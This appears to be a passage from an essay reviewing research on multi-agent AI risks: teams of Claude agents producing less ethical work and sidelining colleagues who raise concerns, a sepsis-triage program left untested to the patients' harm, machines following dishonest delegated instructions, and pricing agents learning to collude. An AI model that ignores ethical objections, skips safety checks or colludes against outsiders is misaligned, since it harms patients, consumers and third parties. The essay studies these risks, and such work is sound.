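Agents that behave well alone can behave worse as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams using the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write consulting proposals, based on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. On average, human raters scored the single agents' proposals 0.72 out of 1 for ethics and the teams' proposals 0.38.

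Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, tended not to consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them, then stopped writing to them and continued the work without them.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, had almost no gap on the consulting tasks and on a task about hospital patients, but it still had one on a task about recommending news articles. Shen and colleagues found little sign of a gap in two GPT models, but this is only partly reassuring because one of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

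Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. They asked agents to write a program that would decide which of 100 patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. They told the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because 28 patients had sepsis and catching 27 of them would raise the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between exceeding the budget and leaving more patients with sepsis untreated.

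Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

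Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though much less on the news task. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the remedy may not work as well with other models.

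In a sense, these teams cooperated too well with the client and with one another, while the patients who would go untreated were not part of the conversation.

### What people ask their agents to do

People may also ask an agent to do things they would not do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to profit, fewer than a fifth chose full honesty. People cheated less when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) notes that machines also followed completely dishonest instructions much more often than human delegates did.

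Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a benefit of delegation in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022). Groups of six had ten rounds to raise a target sum, and if they failed, each member would probably lose whatever they had kept. Groups that handed all their decisions to agents at the start reached the target more often than groups that played for themselves. Participants nevertheless expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

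The two experiments gave people different reasons to delegate. Lying about a die roll earned money at the researchers' expense, and people could profit by giving an agent a vague goal, without asking it to lie. In the collective game, contributing enough was in everyone's interest, but a player might be tempted to stop after a disappointing round. Players who had already chosen an agent's strategy could no longer stop. Because people who delegate don't make the decision themselves when the time comes, delegation helps when they would have lost patience but does harm when their conscience would have stopped them.

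Even delegation that helps people cooperate might not last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* presents an evolutionary model in which moral AI first increases cooperation but also changes which kinds of people do well. Cooperative preferences can then become rarer, and with them the demand for moral AI. This is a theoretical possibility, and the experiments on delegation were too short to detect it.

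### Deals that leave people out

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, they may come into conflict, or they may collude, cooperating when they should not. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which draws on this work, points out that testing agents one at a time can miss such failures. Better cooperation would help with the first two kinds but make collusion easier.

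Pricing is the best-studied example. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulation. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that agents based on GPT-4 also reached high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions could raise prices further.

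*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, provides some evidence from real markets. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used it, so the result is less certain than a simulation's, but the higher margins came from real drivers.

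Cooperation between agents can harm outsiders even when nobody breaks a law. Imagine three companies with automated farms along a river, and a village downstream that uses the remaining water. The companies' agents discuss widening a canal that diverts water to the farms. Each company can spend up to 10 units on the canal. For every 10 units spent, each of the three companies gains 7 and the village loses 15.

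| Companies that pay | Each company that pays | Each company that does not | Village | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 7 | −15 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | −30 | −8 |
| 3 | 11 | – | −45 | −12 |

The three companies are playing a public goods game with each other. Each company saves 3 units by not paying, so agents as selfish as o1 would free-ride and leave the canal as it is, which is safer for the village. Agents that can trust each other would all pay. That is the best outcome for the three companies combined, but the village loses more than they gain.

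Like the landlord's tenants, the villagers have little to bargain with if the farms no longer need their labour. The agents may be honest and keep every promise, but the villagers have still lost standing, because others can now decide how much water the villagers get without asking them.

Cooperation between agents can help outsiders. If the three companies had been polluting the river, an agreement between their agents to stop would have helped the village too. Developers could also train agents to give weight to the interests of people outside a deal, although the experiments on teams suggest such training can fail when agents divide up the work.

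Giving the village its own agent would protect it less than an enforceable right to the water. Even a skilful agent could offer only what the villagers had. It might pay the companies 39 units to leave the river alone, which is more than the 33 they would gain from the canal and less than the 45 the village would lose. Both sides would prefer this to the wider canal, but the villagers would have paid to keep water they already had. If they had an enforceable right to it, the companies would have to offer at least 45 units for something worth 33 to them, so their agents would drop the plan.
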